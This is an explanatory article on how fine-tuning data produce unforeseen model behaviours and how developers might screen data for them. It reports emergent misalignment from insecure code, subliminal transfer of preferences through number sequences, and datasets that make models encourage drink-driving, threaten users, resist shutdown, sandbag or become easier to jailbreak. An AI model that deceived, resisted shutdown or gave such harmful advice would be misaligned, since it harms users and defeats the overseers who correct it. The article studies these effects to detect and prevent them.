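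A rare quirk can become a strong habit if the reward slightly favours it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 2 per cent of its answers and those answers receive 0.2 more reward than others. The formula that Bhalla and colleagues use for preference training also describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β, the strength of that penalty, is 0.05, the odds that an answer mentions goblins rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the share of such answers rises from 2 to 53 per cent. This can happen even if no prompt mentions goblins. The starting model and the reward cause the habit together, since the reward cannot reinforce mentions of goblins that the model never produces. The direct test is to rerun the training with the same prompts and starting model but a different reward.

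### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing by text search | Seconds | The model could have learned the behaviour from this text |
| Influence estimate | Minutes to hours for up to 100,000 examples; far more for a whole corpus | This text probably affected the behaviour more than most others did |
| Retraining test | At least two training runs, and many more for small effects | These data made a difference, given this starting model and these settings |

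A search is enough to find where a phrase or fact appears in the data. For a habit with no fixed wording, Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to pick a few hundred documents and an influence estimate to reorder them. This saves a lot of computing, but it misses any influential document that shares no words with the query. Adding a random sample of other documents would show how much the BM25 search misses.

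Before deleting data or announcing a cause, a developer should retrain the model without the whole group of suspected examples and their near-copies, because duplicates left in the data can hide the effect of the removal. The developer should also train a second model without a random set of the same size, to separate the effect of removing these particular examples from the effect of having less data. All versions need the same starting model, number of steps and settings, and several seeds unless the effect is very large. It also helps to measure the abilities that the data were supposed to teach. Relabelling or balancing the examples is often more informative than deleting them, as it was when Movva and colleagues swapped the labels in LMArena's pairs.

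If retraining a model without the suspected examples removes the behaviour, those examples contributed to it, but other data may have been just as necessary. If the behaviour remains, the reason is harder to identify, because it may come from the starting model or from other examples that teach the same thing. Training the starting model on the suspected examples alone can help distinguish these possibilities. If the behaviour appears and the starting model did not have it, the suspected examples are enough to produce it, even though the rest of the dataset can produce it too.

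These tests are practical for fine-tuning, where a run may take less than an hour. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, which included pretraining on up to 5.6 billion tokens, would take about 730 hours (a month) on one graphics processor. The Olmo 3 models are much larger and were trained on about a thousand times as much text. For a behaviour that comes from pretraining, developers will usually have to run the test on a small model, and the result may not hold for the large one.

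## Datasets whose effects readers do not foresee

Developers can run a retraining test only after someone has noticed a behaviour. They would rather read the data first and predict what training on it will do. In several experiments, a person could have read every record without foreseeing the result. The records range from code with visible faults to plain lists of numbers.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

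In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows one such answer, a function meant to fetch alerts only from one company's web addresses. An unescaped dot in its search pattern matches any character, so the function also accepts evil-mycompany.com, which an outsider could register. A careful programmer could spot the hole and would predict that a model trained on such answers will write insecure code.

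Models trained on code with security holes wrote insecure code themselves, but they also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that neither secure code nor insecure code with a stated educational purpose had this effect. The effect therefore depended on both the security holes and the lack of a harmless reason for them in the conversation. A reader checking the code for errors would hardly think to record that such a reason was missing.

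*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts also failed to predict the result when surveyed. The survey was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had planned it in writing beforehand.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. Li and colleagues trained four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on the insecure code and gave them ordinary prompts from Chatbot Arena. A language model rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 28, compared with 50 when the researchers instructed the original models to be evil. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion, a range that would include all four of Li and colleagues' models.

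Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model's misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A LessWrong post, *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, reports that a small model fine-tuned on several harmless datasets also counted as misaligned under the usual test. The effect is real, since several teams have reproduced it, but a published rate is a poor guide to its severity.

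### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model on bird names that were merely out of date, not faulty like insecure code. The model began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list this dataset among six that Betley's team used to demonstrate "weird generalization", in which a narrow habit spreads into much broader behavior.

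*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a related case, reproduced with Qwen3-14B. The training data only match numbers to places. For example, when the user asks for a place related to the number 91, the answer is "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk in Poland. None of the records contains nationalist text, yet the trained model mentioned German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted.

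Someone who knows birds or European history could notice that the names are old, but it is much harder to guess how broadly a model will generalize from them. Like the numbered cooking answers, the bird records fit both a narrow habit (using old names for birds) and a broad one (answering like someone from that period).

Ye and colleagues test for the nineteenth-century persona with 81 questions, such as where most people buy their food nowadays. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, scored zero before any fine-tuning. They found more than 500 datasets besides the bird names that gave it some of the persona.

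### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a reader has almost nothing to notice. A "teacher" model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model picks up the trait by training on the data. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

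1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. They had this teacher continue short sequences of numbers, 30,000 times.
3. They removed badly formatted answers and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those answers and asked it for its favourite.

A control student was trained on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a teacher instructed to love Trump named him in about 78 per cent.

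Teachers passed on preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. When the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named that animal less often than the control did. Ministral 8B hardly changed. Replacing the numbers with chess moves usually weakened the effect. Restricting the numbers to a single digit strengthened it, although the team had expected the opposite.

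The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5, and they concluded that the two kinds were not meaningfully separable. But the classifier judged one sequence at a time. If it kept that score on 10,000 new sequences of each kind, its AUC would be about seven standard errors above chance, so a comparison of whole datasets might well detect a difference. An analyst still could not tell from that comparison that the difference had to do with pandas.

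The frequencies of individual numbers can contain much of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often biased teachers used each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

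### How much depends on a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning by the fact that teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose that the trait is a small shift Δ in the model's internal state. According to Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, training on the teacher's numbers initially pushes the student towards FΔ instead of Δ. F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly each possible shift changes the predicted numbers. The overlap between this push and the trait is

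Δᵀ(FΔ) ≥ 0

because a Fisher matrix can never make this product negative. Imitating the numbers should therefore move the student towards the trait, or at least not away from it. The argument holds only for small steps without random noise, so it does not rule out results like the one with elephants.

If Δ is (1, 1) and F multiplies the first part by 0.9 and the second by 0.01, the push is (0.9, 0.01), so the student learns the second part very slowly. Sampling adds noise, so published demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. When Chen and colleagues gave the student the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled text, a few hundred examples were enough to recover Δ almost exactly.

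A model with a different starting point may represent the same trait differently, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer. They compared many students with controls and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

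| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

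Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting model, but sharing one makes it much stronger and more reliable. Sharing one still does not guarantee transfer, since the Ministral students started from the same model as their teachers and learned almost nothing.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal state. Removing that direction while the teacher generated the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, small add-ons that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the parameters, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

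In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the students wrote their own training text by continuing ordinary documents. The teacher only supplied probabilities for each next token, which the students learned to match. The students still picked up the teacher's preference, and training on a few hundred distinct texts had about 90 per cent of the effect of training on 20,000. An analyst who read those texts would find only the student's own writing, with mentions of the target animal filtered out. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that it passed on misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning on a teacher's text.

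### Thousands of datasets with surprising side effects

Before November 2026, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these. Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, then released 6,575. Most contain about 150 prompts with answers, and many look as natural to a language model as real fine-tuning data.

The collection covers eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drink-driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. To measure them, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset and asked the resulting model 75 to 96 questions. A dataset qualified if the fine-tuned model's score rose above the 95 per cent confidence interval for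 the untuned model and at least three answers showed the behaviour.

One of the drink-driving datasets consists of help with everyday tasks, such as making two dinners from a rotisserie chicken, replacing cumin in taco meat and explaining to a child why we carry the one. After training, the model's answer to a user who had drunk two glasses of wine included "You can definitely drive home" and, later, advice not to drive for 24 hours. The model's average score for encouraging drink-driving rose from about 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

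A reader of the cooking answers could have predicted a friendlier model, or one that gives more recipes, just as easily as the actual behaviour. The breezy reassurance in many of the answers might seem like a clue in hindsight, but all three language models that tried to identify the behaviour from the data chose the wrong one.

One dataset led the model to threaten users, though only three of its 96 answers showed any sign of this behavior.

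### Whether people can predict the effects

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read nine datasets each and choose which of the eight behaviours training would produce. One of the nine was an attention check that openly displayed its behaviour, and the team excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They saw ten records at first and could open the rest, which they did in 35 per cent of cases. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset.

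After the study, the team discovered that most datasets produced several behaviours, so they counted a prediction as correct if it named any of them. Random guessing would then be right about half the time. They also report the original scoring, which accepts only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce:

| | Any behaviour produced | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
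| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Much of the 86 per cent comes from one common answer, that the trained model would resist shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged each of the 64 datasets three times, making 192 predictions. It named the intended behaviour in 110 of them and resistance to shutdown in another 64. Of those 64 predictions, 44 counted as correct, because training on 43 of the datasets produced resistance to shutdown. Someone who gave this answer every time without reading anything would have been right for 67 per cent of the datasets, slightly more often than the researchers were.

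The narrower scoring is therefore more informative about what people can foresee by reading the data. By that measure, the researchers did better than chance but were still wrong about four times in five, even with the right answer in a list of eight, and a developer inspecting real data has no such list.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead shows that the texts contained clues people missed, though the comparison is not quite fair because the model received every record and most people read only a few. Larger models were not consistently better at the task. In a harder test without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 could make up to four guesses, and none matched the intended effect for 19 per cent of the whole collection.

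### Transfer, failed repetitions and selection

Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on the datasets, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. In 72 per cent of cases, the side effect appeared in all five. The share was 85 per cent for the nineteenth-century persona but 55 per cent for drink-driving. The most surprising datasets transferred least often. When all three language models had failed to identify the behaviour, only 53 per cent of datasets produced it in every trained model, compared with 84 per cent when all three had succeeded.

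The team's conclusion that the side effects are largely properties of the data is too strong for some behaviours. In later work, they found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was sometimes enough to pass their original threshold, so some of the apparent transfer may be an effect that almost any fine-tuning would have on these models. To rule this out, an extended release with 18 behaviours compares each dataset with 40 random samples of Tülu 3's fine-tuning records and requires a clearly larger effect.

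Even under the stricter rule, the effects did not always replicate. When the team retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from the extended release, only 66 per cent passed again. The failures were mostly datasets with weak effects, some of which had probably passed the first time by luck. Ye and colleagues note that Betley's team saw similar instability in its experiments on weird generalisation. Of the datasets that passed again, 96 per cent also produced at least one other behaviour, with an average of four.

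These figures do not measure how often ordinary data has surprising effects, because the team searched for datasets that would have an effect and look innocent. The human study was also selective, drawing equally on datasets that none, one, two or all three of the language models had identified. The dishonesty that Anthropic linked to Claude Opus 4.7's business training suggests that such effects also occur in real products, but one case cannot show how common they are. To estimate that, researchers could take random portions of ordinary fine-tuning data, ask people to predict the effects of each, then train on each portion and test for a wide range of behaviours.

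### Ordinary learning or a persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment may seem mysterious, but models are simply learning from patterns in their data. They collected 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to the prompts that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

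The correlation is partly a product of the method, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model. But they found the same trend across many layers, and changing the data also changed the effect. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example by turning a false rule about who may donate blood into a function, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

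On the rival account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning brings out one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature inside misaligned models. Strengthening it made models misbehave more, and weakening it made them misbehave less. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that characters trained in one domain also appeared in advice about health, careers and car maintenance. A flattering character spread readily, and an evil one spread less readily.

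Li and colleagues give two arguments against the persona account. The first is that the internal directions associated with misalignment differ between datasets. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. This is good evidence against a single evil persona shared by all such models, though different datasets could still bring out different personas.

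Their second argument is weaker. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance from the training data no longer predicted how evil the answers were. The average correlation was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. A persona acquired through training could also appear more in familiar situations, whereas a prompt imposes one everywhere.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) complicates both accounts. Fine-tuning models to play a character changed little of what they internally represented as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed it broadly, even on subjects far from the training data. So if a misaligned model has taken on a persona, it does not seem to be merely playing a character.

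Some of the change may be a loss of earlier safety training rather than a new character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may partly make a model forget this training, and an early replication on LessWrong described the insecure-code model as "unfiltered, not unaligned". The most common side effect in Ye and colleagues' collection fits this explanation. They think fine-tuning makes models more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, where the original model would have given a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

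The data account and the persona account mostly address different questions. Distance helps predict where a model will misbehave, once someone knows which misbehaviour to look for. A persona would explain why malicious advice and deception appear together. Neither account would have let a reader predict the drink-driving result from the data about taco meat.

### Data, reader or theory

In subliminal learning, the data itself partly limits what readers can foresee. The same numbers can change one student model strongly and another hardly at all, so no one could predict their effect without knowing which model will train on them. When students train on their own text, the cause lies outside the text, so reading it more carefully would not help.

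Even when prompts and answers are readable, people can fail to foresee their effects, partly because they attend to the wrong features. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the words through which bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment. In a Llama model, the important words were seldom medical and tended to express unwarranted certainty. Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned fresh models, keeping them from learning from the most important words, and misalignment fell 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen. Ignoring the same number of random words made no difference. The certainty was visible in the text, but a doctor checking the advice would probably have concentrated on the medical content.

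Topic maps encourage the same mistake. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that emergent misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. A map organised by subject would separate medical advice from financial advice, although the task in both is to advise someone. Even the length of answers can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the main reason was a difference in answer length.

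The largest gap is in the theory of generalisation. Even a reader who could list every pattern in a dataset, including tone, certainty and length, would still need to know which patterns the model will learn and how far it will extend them. There are some regularities. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that models can learn the narrow fault alone, but that the general version is more stable and efficient, which helps to explain why training tends to produce it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate of a trained behaviour within its own domain predicts the rate outside it, and that this relationship is roughly the same across five models. But the prediction requires a model already trained on the data, and a developer must already know which behaviour to measure.

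## Screening data with a model before training

Running a dataset through a model before training on it might show which patterns in the data the model will learn, because the model's internal states for each record can reflect regularities that people overlook.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. Runjin Chen and four colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model writes some answers that show the trait and some that do not, and the vector is the difference between the average internal states of the two groups:

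v = average state with the trait − average state without it

Bunka uses the same kind of subtraction for its semantic frames, but with a separate embedding model, whereas a persona vector comes from the model that will be trained on the data.

To screen a dataset, an analyst runs each training answer through the model and measures how far the model's state h extends along the vector, which is v · h / ‖v‖. The analyst repeats this for the model's own answers to the same prompts and compares the averages. If the training answers average 2.1 on a flattery vector and the model's own answers average 2.0, training should push the model slightly towards flattery. If single answers typically vary by 2 points, nobody could notice a difference of 0.1 by reading them. With 10,000 answers, though, each average has a standard error of only 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. How much the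 model's behaviour would change also depends on the training settings.

An analyst has to name a trait before computing its persona vector, so this method can't find side effects that nobody has thought of. Training data may also produce a trait that it doesn't resemble, which is probably why a similar projection sometimes failed on Kowal and colleagues' mathematics data.

### Data2Behavior: adding the data to an untrained model

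Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to simulate the effect of training without doing any. They call this task Data2Behavior. Their method runs each training record through the untrained model, takes the internal state at the last token and averages these states over the dataset. It then asks the model test questions while adding a multiple of that average to its internal state at every layer:

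a′ = a + αh

Here a is the model's state on the question, h is the average for the dataset, and α is a scaling coefficient. If the model names pandas as its favourite animal more often than before, the method predicts that training on the dataset will have the same effect.

The team tested the method on subliminal-learning data. A teacher model, instructed to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City, had written answers to unrelated requests, such as extending a list of numbers or generating a rhyme scheme. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

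| Teacher's favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts got the direction right in three of four cases, but the one for Reagan missed most of a very large rise. Results were similar on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose preference for pandas reached 63.4 per cent after training, compared with a forecast of 23.2 per cent.

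A keyword search and a screen by GPT-4o both scored zero on all four datasets, although the team had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and asked it to watch for themes such as taxes and free markets. But people and language models had already filtered the datasets to remove anything related to the teacher's favourite, so these two screens had little left to find. The comparison shows that the internal states contain a signal that such filters miss, but not how the methods would compare on unfiltered data.

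The forecast depends heavily on the scaling coefficient, α. In one test with 32 of the Reagan records, it was 18.8 per cent with α = 1, 21.4 per cent with α = 2 and 3.2 per cent with α = 3. The model starts to produce repetitive nonsense at about α = 3. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and chose the one that brought out the trait most strongly while the model remained coherent. This rule can hardly ever forecast a fall, because α = 0 is one of the options and always gives the original rate. Predicting a rise every time would have got the direction right equally often on these four datasets.

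Training on ordinary data, from a teacher with no favourite city, reduced the model's preference for New York to 0.8 per cent. The biased data raised the preference slightly compared with that control. The method forecast no notable change from the ordinary data, so it missed a fall of 75 points. The team had recorded any forecast change below a certain threshold as zero, and the threshold varied with the model and task. This prevented false alarms on the ordinary datasets, but a threshold fixed in advance would make a fairer test.

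Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would comply with 200 prompts designed to get around its safety training. Before training on the new data, the model complied 40.75 per cent of the time. After training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety, it complied 44.85 per cent of the time, against a forecast of 52.1 per cent. After training on harmless instructions about safety topics, it complied 41.85 per cent of the time, against a forecast of 47.25 per cent. This second forecast is doubtful, because subtracting the data's average from the model's state raised compliance about as much as adding it did, to 48 per cent at α = −2. For the instructions without safety topics, subtracting made almost no difference, so that forecast is more credible.

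All the records in each biased dataset came from the biased teacher, which makes the test easier than most real screening. Four Reagan records were enough to produce a forecast of 15.6 per cent. In a mixed dataset where a share ρ of the records is biased, the average is

h = h_ordinary + ρ(h_biased − h_ordinary)

If ρ is 5 per cent, the part of the average that distinguishes the biased data is a twentieth as large as in an unmixed dataset. Making α twenty times larger would restore it, but the model already broke down at α = 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave the problem for later work.

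A forecast for the panda data took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds. At 42 minutes, fine-tuning is short enough that a developer with a dataset of this size could simply train the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for large training runs, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for them.

### Forecasting what preference training will change

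Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what separates chosen from rejected responses, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does, so they didn't need to name a trait in advance. They then trained a chatbot on the data to see whether it changed as predicted.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, after the model was fine-tuned on the instructions in Dolci, the collection behind Olmo 3. Features that tend to be active together form a concept, such as refusal or religious doctrine. The forecast for each concept depends on how much more often it appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. To analyze one part of the dataset, the method subtracts the difference found in the rest, because chosen responses may activate more features throughout the dataset simply by being longer.

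After preference training on Dolci, the forecasts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the concepts had changed in the model's answers (R² = 0.9). Separate forecasts for different kinds of prompt accounted for 58 per cent. These are harder to make because one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the high R² of 0.9 shows that the method can forecast what a model will do with familiar requests. A different test would have to show whether it can also forecast side effects on other subjects, such as the drink-driving advice that came from cooking tips.

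One forecast did hold up on outside benchmarks. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen response fulfils an unsafe request, so Bhalla and colleagues expected preference training to make the model easier to jailbreak (to get it to ignore its safety training). It did, and the same happened with three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which a developer would want.

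The detailed version pointed to some odder things a model could learn from the data. After training, the model flattered users more when they proposed speculative physics, and it wrote more questionable fan fiction. It also got better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and it added more links, nearly all of them invented, to its answers on sensitive topics.

### Four ways to remove a concept from the learning signal

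A developer who sees such a forecast can try to stop the model from learning the concept. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways of doing this:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples that contain the concept, or only the tokens that express it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.
- **Activation steering** adds the concept's direction to the model's internal state during training. The model then already expresses the concept and has less reason to learn it.
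- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the concept during training. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In reward shaping, the new reward is r′ = r − λs, where s is the concept's score and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose flattery adds 1 to the reward and β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e, or about 2.7. If λs is 1, the correction cancels this effect. If λs is 2, training multiplies the odds by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so flattery becomes rarer than it was before training. Reward shaping can thus reverse the data's influence, which filtering can only remove.

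The team first planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and frequent mentions of goblins in Dolci by rewriting 5 per cent of it. All four methods could reduce these traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness that are spread over a whole answer.

Reward shaping and removing tokens worked best for reducing formatting. The targets were bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables, which software can count exactly. Most versions of the methods affected more than their target, so an attempt to reduce bold text also reduced tables and emoji. Versions based on sparse autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the formatting.

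Reward shaping most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Activation steering at first seemed to weaken the direction in the model that controls refusal. It worked better when applied to the rejected responses, which were training the model not to refuse.

The four odd behaviours were much harder to remove. The best method reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Questionable fan fiction still increased after the team filtered out the relevant preference pairs. The team then found many more such stories in the fine-tuning data. The model had probably learned the habit there, and other preference pairs may have strengthened it. Screening only one stage of training can therefore identify a real pattern without giving the developer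 a way to stop it.

### Alignment forecasting

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) go back to reading the training text, so they can also make forecasts for models whose internal states are not public. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including deception, flattery and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

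The team trained the models, then tested them for each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question 20 times. Every question has one misaligned option. A failure counts as having emerged if the model picks that option significantly more often than before training, and the increase is larger than harmless training data would normally cause in the same model.

When Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models directly for forecasts, the models' AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. They therefore built a forecaster that uses logistic regression to turn four numbers into a probability. To produce the first two, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 records and writes a short report on any harmful patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores how coherently the data push a model towards each of the 16 failures. The first number is the score for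 the failure being forecast. The second is the highest score for any failure, included because data that cause one failure usually cause several. The third is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, and the fourth is how often the model picked the misaligned option before training.

The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets that the forecaster had not seen, which gave 426 questions. The forecaster's AUC was 0.801. Language models that were given the results of weaker models trained on the same data reached only 0.72 to 0.76, so in this test reading the data well helped prediction more than having the results of several trial runs.

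However, the datasets suit a method that reads text. Each of the ten harmful ones has a fault that GPT-5 could identify, such as invented medical statistics or confident predictions of share prices. None consists of number sequences from a biased teacher model, on which a model reading the data would presumably do no better than GPT-4o did for Wang and colleagues.

### How to score a screen

How useful a warning is depends on how common real problems are. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, Chen and colleagues' forecaster is right 69.7 per cent of the time. Suppose that it is right 70 per cent of the time for both kinds, and that a developer asks it 1,000 questions:

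| Share of questions where the failure would emerge | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in the benchmark | 154 | 234 | 40% |
| 1% | 7 | 297 | 2% |

Nobody knows the share for ordinary training data, but it is probably well below 22 per cent for serious failures. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can check each one with a short training run, but they waste a lot of useful data if the developer discards everything that is flagged.

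Base rates can also make a screen look better than it is. Some failures emerge more often than others whatever the data, and a forecaster that uses only each failure's past frequency has an AUC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 language models. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, so its AUC fell to exactly 0.5 when Chen and colleagues scored each failure separately. The full forecaster still scored about 0.79. The separate scores are more useful to a developer choosing between datasets.

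The probabilities need checking as well as the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 22 per cent for every question would score about 0.17, and the full forecaster scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers and no regression, ranked the questions almost as well as the full forecaster, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

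Screens should also be tested on mixed data, since real collections rarely consist entirely of harmful records. Chen and colleagues made a set of 1,000 records, a quarter of them flattering business advice and another quarter coding answers that showed sandbagging. A language model looking for bad records found 2 per cent of the sandbagging. When guided by the forecaster's output, it found 21 per cent, but still missed most of it.

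They then used the forecaster to remove 244 of 1,000 records from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and compared this with removing 244 at random. The table shows how far training raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points:

| Model | All records | Forecaster's choice removed | Random records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
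| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, removing records at random worked better than using the filter. Without this random comparison, the filter would have seemed to help all three models. Most of the differences are also small, and when another model held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1 to look for bad behaviour, the version trained on filtered data was not clearly better than the one trained on unfiltered data.

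The hardest requirement is to catch behaviours that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the same 16 failures it had learned from, and it has no base rate for a failure that has never come up. They suggest withholding some failures from the forecaster and testing whether its highest score still gives a warning.

The 6,575 datasets from Ye and colleagues would make a demanding test of this kind, but they can't be used alone to measure false alarms. Every one of them tested positive for a side effect, so a screen that always gave a warning would get a perfect score. The harmless cases could come from random samples of ordinary fine-tuning data and from the 2,544 candidates that Ye and colleagues rejected, most of which were designed to have an effect but did not clearly show one. Someone would first have to train on all of these and test for every behaviour on the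 list, since a dataset that fails to produce one side effect may well produce another.
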